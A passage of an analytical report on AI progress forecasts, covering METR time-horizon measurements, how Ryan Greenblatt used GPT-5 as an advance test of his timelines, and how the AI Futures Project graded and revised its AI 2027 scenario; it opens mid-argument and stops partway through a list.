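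Whether this answers Ord depends on how fast costs rise with task length. Suppose an agent costs 3% as much as a person. If its costs double whenever the task length doubles, it still costs 3% as much for a month-long task. If its costs quadruple instead, that percentage doubles each time and reaches about 100% after five doublings of task length, which would take less than two years at 135 days each. Woodruff's evidence favours the first pattern for the tasks that METR has. It is less informative about tasks much longer than 30 hours, and it does little to answer Ord's point about the cost of training, because a model that is cheap to run can still be very expensive to improve.

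Spending inside OpenAI suggests that running costs are not yet holding back AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the median researcher's use of coding agents in October at $2,400 a day at public prices, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months, or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But spending cannot keep growing by 62% a month, because that would multiply it more than 300 times in a year.

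Researchers also disagree about how much of the recent acceleration came from spending. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after studying Anthropic from inside, was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration there. METR estimated that about 80% of it came from using AI in research. It saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the study.

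The two explanations imply different future trends. If higher spending caused the acceleration, growth should slow when budgets rise more slowly. If AI caused it, better models should speed up research further, at least until researchers run short of something AI cannot supply.

### Measurements from autumn 2026

METR published its Anthropic study on 5 November. Its main estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the pace rose by a factor of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

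That estimate uses growth between 2023 and 2025 as its baseline, and Infobae notes METR's caution that this growth may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was a fifth higher than the one METR used, a 1.9-fold increase would shrink to about 1.6-fold. METR also says the index covers easily checked work and may exaggerate the real improvement.

As soon as people saw METR's graph, they again argued over whether progress had jumped once or the trend had become faster. Mowshowitz wrote that, from public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a one-off step and the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but the unreleased models on the graph ruled this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well. On that reading, progress is still accelerating,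 but by less than METR's figure.

Outsiders cannot settle this from the published evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

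*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The higher figure is consistent with further acceleration, but the difference is small and the two figures come from different versions of the index.

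METR published its newest capability measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

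AI's performance on real research could trail its performance on easily checked tasks by a constant factor, or it could be improving more slowly. Naam estimates that the length of real task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizons for real work and benchmarks both doubled every 130 days, real work would stay a little under two years behind. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

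OpenAI's results at lower success rates look better. In March its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend of doubling every seven months. However, iXBT notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

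Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

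## GPT-5 as a test set in advance

In July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025* what he expected from the model and which results would change his mind. Many people had promised to reconsider their timelines after the next release, and his note lets readers check what one forecaster did when it came.

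### Why Greenblatt had expected fast progress

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, Greenblatt saw several reasons why AI might improve unusually fast in 2025. Companies were still using little computing power for RL, so they could increase it many times over. That would help a lot if they could train models directly on useful work, or if skills learned on contest problems carried over to it. OpenAI also seemed to have focused on problems that a model answers in a single reply, and might not yet have tried hard to train software agents, which work through many steps with tools. And larger pretraining runs might still improve models, if earlier ones had gone wrong for more or less accidental reasons.

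By July he had lost some of this confidence. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were weaker than he would have expected if a lot of RL on software tasks could easily bring massive gains, though Anthropic may simply have been worse at RL than OpenAI. No company had shown a much better model whose gains came from pretraining. OpenAI had released nothing substantially better than o3 at software engineering in the seven months since announcing it, though o3 had been public for only three of them. He also now thought that OpenAI had trained o3 on software more than he first assumed, and that the returns had not been very large. xAI had scaled up its training a great deal, but he gave that less weight because the company might have done it badly.

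He worried that he was still relying on old conclusions and had not changed his timeline enough. But he expected GPT-5 within three weeks, and according to rumours, OpenAI had focused it much more on practical software engineering, so its performance would show whether OpenAI had been missing easy gains there. He decided to reassess two to six weeks after the release, when people would understand its abilities better.

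### How he reached 2.75 hours

Greenblatt started from o3's 50% time horizon of 1.5 hours and used the faster of METR's two trends, in which horizons double every four months. He expected GPT-5 about four months after o3's release, which allows one doubling:

1.5 hours × 2^(4/4) = 3 hours

He thought GPT-5 was more likely to fall below this figure than above it. The trend was already steep, Opus 4 had disappointed him, some early reports about GPT-5 were lukewarm, and METR's tasks might understate long horizons. He therefore lowered his median to 2.75 hours, with a wide range around it.

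A horizon above six hours would have meant two doublings in the time the trend allowed for one. In that case, he wrote, software progress in 2025 would have been fast, and the natural guess would be that it would continue. He considered this plausible but unlikely. If GPT-5 came in below the trend, he would consider the case against fast progress from RL on software pretty strong. He wanted to judge the result on several measures, including METR's.

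He also warned that a result below the trend would be harder to recognise than one far above it, because it is hard to tell a two-hour horizon from a three-hour one. If METR's success curve is as steep as GPT-5's turned out to be, a model with a three-hour horizon has only about a 58% chance of completing a two-hour task, compared with 50% for a model with a two-hour horizon. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks of one to four hours, and the difference across them comes to about one extra success.

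The first version of his note gave a median of 3.5 hours for GPT-5's horizon and a threshold of eight hours for fast progress, because he had mistakenly taken o3's horizon to be two hours. When he corrected this, both numbers fell, but he still expected GPT-5's horizon to be about 1.8 times o3's and still set the threshold at four times o3's. When METR later changed its tasks, these ratios became more useful than the figures in hours.

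### METR's first result

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, a figure that METR repeated in its evaluation of a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That is 28 minutes below Greenblatt's median. On the four-month trend, the shortfall comes to:

log2(165/137) × 4 months ≈ 1.1 months

GPT-5 therefore did about as well as his forecast implied for a model released a month earlier. It was about a month and a half behind if measured against the full trend value of three hours.

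Greenblatt's median was 20% above the result, a gap too small for METR to measure. In METR (2026), a post on the limits of time horizons, one of the method's main developers says that the error bars have usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are only somewhat more precise, and the developer says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

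GPT-5 was also roughly a month behind on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A commenter under his note estimated that a 2.75-hour horizon corresponded to a score of 78–80%, and a later comment gave OpenAI's score as 75%. The first commenter had seen the best score rise by about 3.5 percentage points a month, so a gap of 3–5 points is about a month of progress. This makes it a little more likely that the small shortfall was real, though both tests cover the same kind of work.

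Some of GPT-5's failures, however, were due to faults in METR's tasks, a few of which were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent did not have. A commenter reported that GPT-5's horizon rose to 2 hours 41 minutes without these spurious failures, four minutes short of the forecast. When METR later left out seven problem tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by about 28%, which would put it at roughly 2 hours 55 minutes.

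These higher figures do not show that Greenblatt's forecast was right. METR calls the procedure highly biased because its staff looked for faults only in failed runs. His forecast also started from o3's uncorrected horizon. Leaving out the same seven tasks raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by about as much as GPT-5's, so it would probably have raised o3's horizon too, and therefore his forecast.

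### The January 2026 remeasurement

METR tested both models on its larger task set, which allows a fairer comparison. In January 2026 it estimated time horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 121 minutes for o3. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 1.77 times o3's, compared with Greenblatt's forecast of 1.83 times.

The table compares these ratios with METR's two trends. It uses the 113 days between o3's release on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5's on 7 August.

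| Forecast or measurement | GPT-5's horizon divided by o3's | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend | 1.45 | 210 days |
| METR's first measurements | 1.49 | 197 days |
| METR's January 2026 measurements | 1.77 | 137 days |
| Greenblatt's median | 1.83 | 129 days |
| Four-month trend | 1.90 | 122 days |
| Greenblatt's threshold for fast progress | 4.00 | 57 days |

Growth from o3 to GPT-5 almost exactly matched the old seven-month trend on METR's first measurements, but was close to the four-month trend on the new ones. Someone who decided in August 2025 that the slow trend had returned would have had to abandon most of that conclusion five months later, though neither model had changed. Both sets of measurements, however, fall well short of Greenblatt's threshold for fast progress. GPT-5 was therefore a good test of whether a very large jump was coming, but not of which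 ordinary trend AI was on.

The January figures are also uncertain. METR's interval for GPT-5 is 117 to 480 minutes and its interval for o3 is 74 to 201, so the two overlap. On the new scale, four times o3's horizon is about 480 minutes, at the top of GPT-5's interval. The ratio between the two models' horizons is more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks tends to shift both estimates in the same direction.

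METR's March 2026 correction may also have changed the ratio. If it lowered GPT-5's estimate by the maximum of 20% and left o3's unchanged, the ratio would fall to about 1.4, slightly below the seven-month trend. The real change was probably much smaller, because METR says the mistake affected models of middling ability least, and by early 2026 both GPT-5 and o3 were well behind the strongest models.

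### The August 2025 update

Greenblatt published his reassessment about two weeks after GPT-5 came out. In the Redwood Research post, he recalled that at the start of 2025 he had given full AI R&D automation about a 25% chance of arriving by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He lowered these estimates to 15% and 45%.

He took ten percentage points from the years before 2029 and moved half to 2029–2032 and half to later dates or never. His median had been the start of 2033. If his probability kept building up after that date at the 7.5 points a year he gave 2029–2032, his median moved about eight months later. So he greatly reduced his chance of very early automation but moved his median only slightly. In effect, he treated the year's evidence as about half as probable if automation was coming before 2029 as if it wasn't.

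He had thought it plausible that 50% horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025. He calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. That was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but he noted that the speedup might be a one-off jump from o3, with progress since then at roughly the old pace. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

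At that rate, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. He put the chance of this happening by the start of 2028 at perhaps 25%, because horizons would have to double every 96 days. His median estimate was that automating research engineering would then take around two more years, and he expected the rest of AI R&D to take another three months to a year and a half. He acknowledged that these gaps would be shorter if horizons grew that fast, but they still made automation before 2029 unlikely. He thought most ways of reaching it before 2028 now involved a large breakthrough rather than steady progress with known methods.

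Some of the same evidence favoured earlier dates. Because progress in 2025 was on or above the long-run trend, it was less likely that AI had begun to level off soon after GPT-4. Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for raising his probability for 2033, since he could extend the trend with more confidence. He decided that the absence of unusually fast progress outweighed this case, but only slightly, so his figure for 2033 fell by five points.

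Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo mainly disagreed about what would happen at longer time horizons. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that steeper-than-exponential growth would make horizons double, on average, at least twice as fast as Greenblatt's 170-day trend before AI reached 80% reliability on month-long tasks. Greenblatt put the chance at 10–15%. GPT-5 was on trend at two hours, but that is little evidence against growth steepening only at longer horizons. Greenblatt also expected a longer gap than Kokotajlo did between month-long benchmark tasks and automated research engineering, and GPT-5's results could not test that difference.

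### Whether he overreacted to one product

A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of a single model. OpenAI might not have been trying to release the most impressive model it could. It might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model possible, to put pressure on Anthropic with low prices, or to avoid alarming the public while it developed better systems. In each case, GPT-5 would understate OpenAI's progress.

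Greenblatt replied that GPT-5 was not the main source of his update. Its release had only prompted him to write up what he had learned during the year, and he agreed that a title referring to 2025 as a whole might have been more accurate. The July note supports his account, since he wrote down most of his reasons in it before anyone had published a measurement of GPT-5.

A rough calculation with invented but reasonable numbers also supports him. If in July he gave a horizon above six hours a 10% chance, and seeing one would have raised his probability of automation by 2029 from 25% to 40%, then ruling it out should have lowered that probability only to about 23%. At least eight of the ten percentage points he removed would then have come from something other than GPT-5.

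But if most of the evidence was already available in July, he should have made most of the change then. As he had suspected, he was behind on updating his forecast, and he used GPT-5's release as a deadline for catching up. Waiting a few weeks did little harm in his case, but someone who kept putting off the same change from one release to the next could hold an outdated forecast for years.

His test also left room for interpretation. He had not said how far below the trend GPT-5 would have to fall, or by how many percentage points each outcome would change his forecast. The first result was below the four-month trend by an amount METR could not reliably detect, so he could have called it a miss or a success without contradicting what he had said. A stricter test would have given a probability for each range of GPT-5's horizon relative to o3's, and a new timeline for each range.

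Other readers questioned how much he relied on METR. One, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the Redwood Research post, agreed that time horizons were the best data available for extrapolation but pointed out that they were only one data set and might not mean what people thought. The January remeasurement supported this worry, at least for the growth between o3 and GPT-5. Another reader had shortened their timeline after the release because they thought an incremental GPT-5 showed rivals that the lead was still open, which would draw more money and talent into the field. This reasoning is speculative, but it shows that a disappointing product can affect forecasts of investment as well as ability.

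After GPT-5, the apparent pace of progress depended on which company a forecaster watched. OpenAI came within three minutes of Greenblatt's median only in November, when METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the same month, and METR initially estimated its time horizon at nearly five hours. Greenblatt shortened his timeline again in 2026.

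### What GPT-5 could not test

One of Greenblatt's original reasons for expecting fast progress was that larger pretraining runs might still produce better models. GPT-5 was a poor test of this because OpenAI seems to have used a smaller training run for it than for the previous model.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations in pretraining to continue OpenAI's hundredfold increase with each whole-number version. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less computing power than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI calls the exact numbers uncertain, and the comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computing power for research and development still rose, by Epoch AI's estimates, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion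 in 2025.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until the first reasoning models in 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training (all training after pretraining, including RL). With the new methods, tripling the small post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the large pretraining budget. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, and a developer using the new methods could match its overall performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

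OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because such training requires a lot of high-quality material and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models had been better at programming. Transformer quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as a disaster.

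GPT-5 was therefore a reasonable test of what more post-training could do on a fairly small base model, but not on a much larger one. In August Greenblatt had taken OpenAI's choice as some evidence that the company expected weak returns from pretraining. Epoch AI's account suggests that these returns were weak partly in comparison with post-training, and perhaps only temporarily. Post-training was good value because OpenAI spent so little on it, but at the rate that spending was growing, it would soon make up much of the total cost. Epoch AI thought such growth could not last much more than a year and that GPT-6 would probably use more computing power than GPT-4.5, unless data or training tasks ran short.

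GPT-5 also lacked some of OpenAI's newest research. In July the company had reported that a model writing proofs in ordinary language earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A commenter under Greenblatt's July note said that OpenAI had ruled out including this work in GPT-5, and wanted to see what came of it, possibly in 2026. Another participant doubted it would help software agents much, because their work is already fairly easy to check. Someone replied that progress on work that is hard to check could determine how soon AI speeds up its own development. The sceptic largely accepted this but still expected no noticeable jump when the methods reached ordinary products, and saw no reason to wait for them.

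### The public argument over the launch

Most of the public compared GPT-5 with what OpenAI had led them to expect. Sam Altman had said using it was like talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. In *GPT-5*, Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" and reported that people were posting ridiculous errors within hours. On the betting site Polymarket, the probability that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. Marcus had already written in *GPT-5 hot take* that AGI in 2027 seemed more remote by the day.

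Marcus was wrong about the release itself. In January, he said in *AGI isn’t coming in 2025* (Marcus, 2025) that GPT-5 might well not appear that year. After the launch, he also admitted that he had expected OpenAI to save the name for something more remarkable.

Marcus complained that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before. But on METR's four-month doubling trend, a new model's time horizon should be only about 18% longer than that of a model released 29 days earlier. GPT-5's was 25% longer than Grok 4's. A small improvement on the previous month's best model is therefore compatible with very fast progress. The improvement was uneven, though, and Marcus was right that GPT-5 did worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles.

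Marcus also concluded that GPT-5 should make it obvious that scaling alone would not lead to AGI. The launch is weak evidence for this if Epoch AI is right that OpenAI used a smaller training run. GPT-4.5 would be a better example, but it had already disappointed people months earlier. Marcus also relied on a new Arizona State University study, which found that step-by-step reasoning broke down on problems unlike those in a model's training data. If that weakness persists, models could keep improving on METR's tasks without becoming generally intelligent, but one product launch is little evidence for or against this.

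*What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* summarised an article that the computer scientist Newport had written for the *New Yorker*. He wrote that some time after GPT-4, larger pretraining runs began to bring smaller gains, so companies turned to post-training, which he compared to tuning a car they had already built. He thought post-training could improve products but would not bring more leaps like the one to GPT-4, and that AI might stay about as good as it was for a while.

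Newport and Epoch AI describe what the companies did in similar terms, but they disagree about how much the tuning helped. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning methods improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. Later models counted against Newport's forecast in software, where METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours six months after GPT-5. His doubts about usefulness had better support, since METR had found little or no productivity gain when experienced open-source programmers used AI tools in early 2025.

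The journalist Garrison Lovely defended the trend in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. He argued that people were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, but had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Some common tests also had no room for another large jump. GPT-4 had raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 44% to 86%, so GPT-5 could not gain another 42 points.

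Lovely used METR's figures to compare the jumps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Horizons grew about 33-fold in the first, from nine seconds to five minutes, and about 27-fold in the second, to 2 hours 17 minutes. He said this suggested a relative slowdown, though he noted that the second gap was shorter, at 29 months against 34. Adjusting for that difference removes the slowdown, because horizons doubled about every 6.7 months in the first period and every 6.1 months in the second. That fits Rob Wiblin's judgement that GPT-5 was on trend.

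Lovely worried that the mistaken impression was already affecting policy. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Soon afterwards Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China, though the timing alone does not show that GPT-5 influenced the decision.

Lovely and Wiblin had a good answer to people who thought progress had stopped. Their answer was weaker against someone like Greenblatt, who had given real weight to progress much faster than the trend, because an on-trend model is evidence against that view. In August 2025, Greenblatt and Marcus therefore both came to see very early dates as less likely. But Greenblatt still gave full AI R&D automation a 45% chance by the start of 2033, while Marcus thought developers would need a different approach to reach AGI at all.

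## AI 2027: new evidence or a revised method

Greenblatt lengthened his timeline in 2025 mainly because of what AI systems had failed to do that year. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timeline more, but mostly because it had rebuilt its forecasting model. In 2026 it moved its dates earlier, and new evidence played a larger part in that change.

### What the scenario predicted

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to the end of 2027. In mid-2025 the first AI agents can run errands on a computer but often bungle them. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research, and by March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", the project's original milestone for automated programming. Such an AI must be as productive as a company would be with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. By the end of 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence.

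AI 2027 describes faster progress than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and according to AI Futures Project, Lifland's medians were 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. Two forecasting models published with the scenario gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the coder, but Lifland chose a later date because he thought the models might be flawed or incomplete. The lack of a superhuman coder in April 2027 would therefore mean that the scenario had missed, but it would not count as a miss for Lifland's forecast.

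Some predictions could be checked within months. The clearest was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, so models had made about a fifth of the predicted gain. Survey respondents were also too optimistic about this test, predicting 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual result was 81%.

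The scenario was more accurate about revenue. It predicted that the leading company would have revenue of $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. But OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, a level the scenario predicted for June.

The descriptive predictions mostly came true, though some were easy. AI 2027 predicted advertisements for an assistant that orders a burrito. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people used it regularly. The prediction that OpenBrain's rivals would be three to nine months behind was less accurate, because the leading American companies were within about two months of one another.

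*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, concluded that events were about one month behind the scenario, because everything due in August had essentially happened by the end of September. The scenario was less than six months old, so one month was a large share of the time elapsed. If five months of predicted events took six months, they happened at about 83% of the predicted speed.

### How the authors calculated 65%

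In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions by the same kind of ratio. In its simplest form, it is:

pace = time the scenario allowed / time it really took

If the scenario puts a result six months after publication and it arrives after nine, the pace is 6/9, or 67%. For a number that rises gradually, a grader can find the date on which the scenario reached today's value, then divide the time from publication to that date by the time from publication to today.

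AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. Dividing the time remaining in the scenario by 0.65 gives new dates. In the scenario, the move from automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and finishes about 33 months after. At the slower pace, these become 32 months (the end of 2027) and 51 months (mid-2029). The group thought even these dates were too early, because it expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years. After adjusting for that, it got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

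The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where events were mostly on pace. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The 65% comes from averaging within categories first, so that computing power would not count for almost half of the total. This makes sense for a forecast of what AI can do, since buying chips on schedule does not guarantee better models. If the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace, the other eight averaged only about 53%.

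A low ratio can also come from a wrong starting estimate. One of the measures was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up its users' work. Replying to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said the pace for uplift was only 17% mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the level. AI Futures Project explained elsewhere that the scenario started too high because METR had not yet published its trial showing that early-2025 tools slowed programmers down.

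For example, a forecaster might think AI makes research 1.2 times as fast and predict that this figure will reach 1.4 in a year. A year later, she learns that the true starting figure was 1.1 and that it has risen to 1.23. The real rise is 0.13, or 65% of the 0.2 she predicted. Measured from her mistaken starting point, the rise is only 0.03, or 15%. She overestimated both the starting figure and its growth, and a single ratio mixes the two errors.

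In August 2026 the team regraded the scenario and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of its speed. Kokotajlo used 75% in his forecast. If the 75% and the February figure are both averages since publication, events since January must have moved at about 88% of the scenario's speed. But the team had dropped expired predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 computing figures, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the change in the list.

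Multiplying the scenario's whole timeline by one number also assumes that later events will be delayed in the same proportion as early ones. Most of the dramatic events in *AI 2027* result from AI speeding up its own development, which the 2025 predictions hardly tested. AI could match the scenario's pace for two years and then fall far behind if this effect is weaker than in the scenario, or catch up after a slow start if it is stronger.

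### titotal's criticism of the curve

One grade in February depended on which version of the team's own forecast was used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon was on schedule compared with a typical model run that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, growing at 1.04 times that run's pace. It was about a third too slow compared with an erroneous curve the team had shared on a graph, growing at 0.66 times that curve's pace.

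The blogger titotal had criticised that graph in June 2025, in a long attack on the scenario's forecasting models. titotal complained that the published curve did not show what the model normally produced. The more serious complaint was about the steeper-than-exponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. titotal argued that the team had little evidence for this shape, that it fitted past horizons poorly, and that it largely determined the answer in advance.

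The shape matters so much because it can make the forecast date barely depend on how good AI is today, in which case measurements of today's AI can do little to change that date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, a horizon of 15 minutes grows to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 34 months. Starting from one second, a horizon 900 times shorter, adds only about 7 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the lower start would add almost four years.

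The team agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and promised to be more careful. It withdrew one argument for the steep curve, which had relied on the gap between public and internal models. It accepted that its forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, did not fit its forecast for time horizons, and that leaving RE-Bench out might be better. It defended guessing the maximum score on that test, arguing that a guess was better than fitting no curve.

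The reply did not resolve the main disagreement. The team kept a steep curve in its next model, arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the time horizon must at some point become infinite. This argument supports expecting the curve to steepen eventually, but it doesn't show that the steepening has begun.

### Where the extra five years came from

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a new model that the team released on 31 December 2025. With every input at Lifland's median value, the old model had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder on a steep curve and September 2028 on an exponential one. The new model gave December 2031. The usual summary, "three to five years later", therefore combines comparisons with two versions of the old model.

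AI Futures Project divided the larger difference into its causes. The figures are approximate.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years |
| Other changes to the model's parameters | 0.4 years |
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff will grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

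Only the first row is a disappointing measurement of AI, and it accounts for about an eighth of the five years. The team says its modelling changes mattered more than new evidence.

Two errors contributed to the two-year row. One was that the old model ignored diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In practice, the easiest improvements come first, so a team that suddenly doubles its output makes faster progress at first, but each further gain is harder. To keep improving software at twice the old pace, the team's output has to keep growing faster than before.

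The old model also overestimated how much AI speeds up research before it reaches the level of a superhuman coder. It assumed that an AI halfway to that milestone would give half the speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale. If a superhuman coder makes research five times as fast, an AI halfway there would already make it √5, or about 2.2, times as fast. The new model has smaller speed-ups at that stage. A bug accounted for half of the difference, and the rest came from choosing a more cautious way to interpolate between today's AI and the milestone.

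The last row corrects an omission in the old model, which included only labour. Even if code could be written instantly, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

None of these corrections depended on AI progress falling short of expectations. The team could have made most of them in April 2025, and its forecasts would have been later from the start. Someone who had never trusted the old model had no reason to lengthen their own timeline by five years when the team fixed it.

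Even the 0.6 years may have been too much. It was based on 80% time horizons, so it left out Claude Opus 4.5's record 50% time horizon. The February grade of 1.04 uses METR's January 2026 remeasurement, which suggests that much of the shortfall came from METR's earlier measurement method.

The assumption titotal had criticized still affected the forecast as much as all the corrections combined. When Kokotajlo ran the new model with an exponential curve instead of a faster-than-exponential one, his date for an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date became 2030.

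### How far the forecasters themselves moved

A forecaster's median can move less than the model's output. Lifland had already predicted a superhuman coder in 2030 when the old model's forecast was late 2028, and he was later glad he had. By the end of 2025, his median for automated coding was around 2032, so his forecast had moved about half as far as the model's.

In January 2026 the team published its past medians for AGI. AI Futures Project gives these dates:

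| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Before AI 2027 was published, the same modeling work led Lifland and Kokotajlo to revise their timelines in opposite directions. Lifland shortened his in early 2025 because the team's models gave earlier dates than he had expected. Kokotajlo lengthened his because one of those models convinced him that a longer series of steps lay between good benchmark scores and automated coding. Both responded reasonably to a result that lay between their original estimates, and neither revision required a change in AI itself.

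Evidence and method are also hard to separate in their reasons. Kokotajlo credited that model for his move to 2028, but suspected that he found it convincing because the slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. Lifland said he moved to 2033 in July because of corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI tools slowed programmers down. He did not say how much each contributed.

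The older entries are harder to compare. The team inferred Kokotajlo's 2018 median of about 2070 from his estimate of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. His 2030 figure from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", which might come before AGI, so a graph of these medians combines forecasts of different events.

The change of coding milestone creates a similar problem. According to an author's comment on the January post, the team was switching from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone. Lifland's move from 2030 to about 2032 therefore understates how much he lengthened his timeline, because the later date is for the easier milestone.

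### The April and August revisions

In December, Kokotajlo had said that his timeline would shorten if time horizons kept growing at their recent pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He thought a slowdown within two years was more likely than not. He also had private information that he expected to move him towards somewhat earlier dates once he learned more. Under conservation of expected evidence, his probabilities should already have reflected any such expected shift, although a median can still move predictably.

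Three months later he moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project lists four changes:

- The team added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. This was new data about AI.
- It switched to METR's larger task set. This was a new measurement of models, including some it had already counted.
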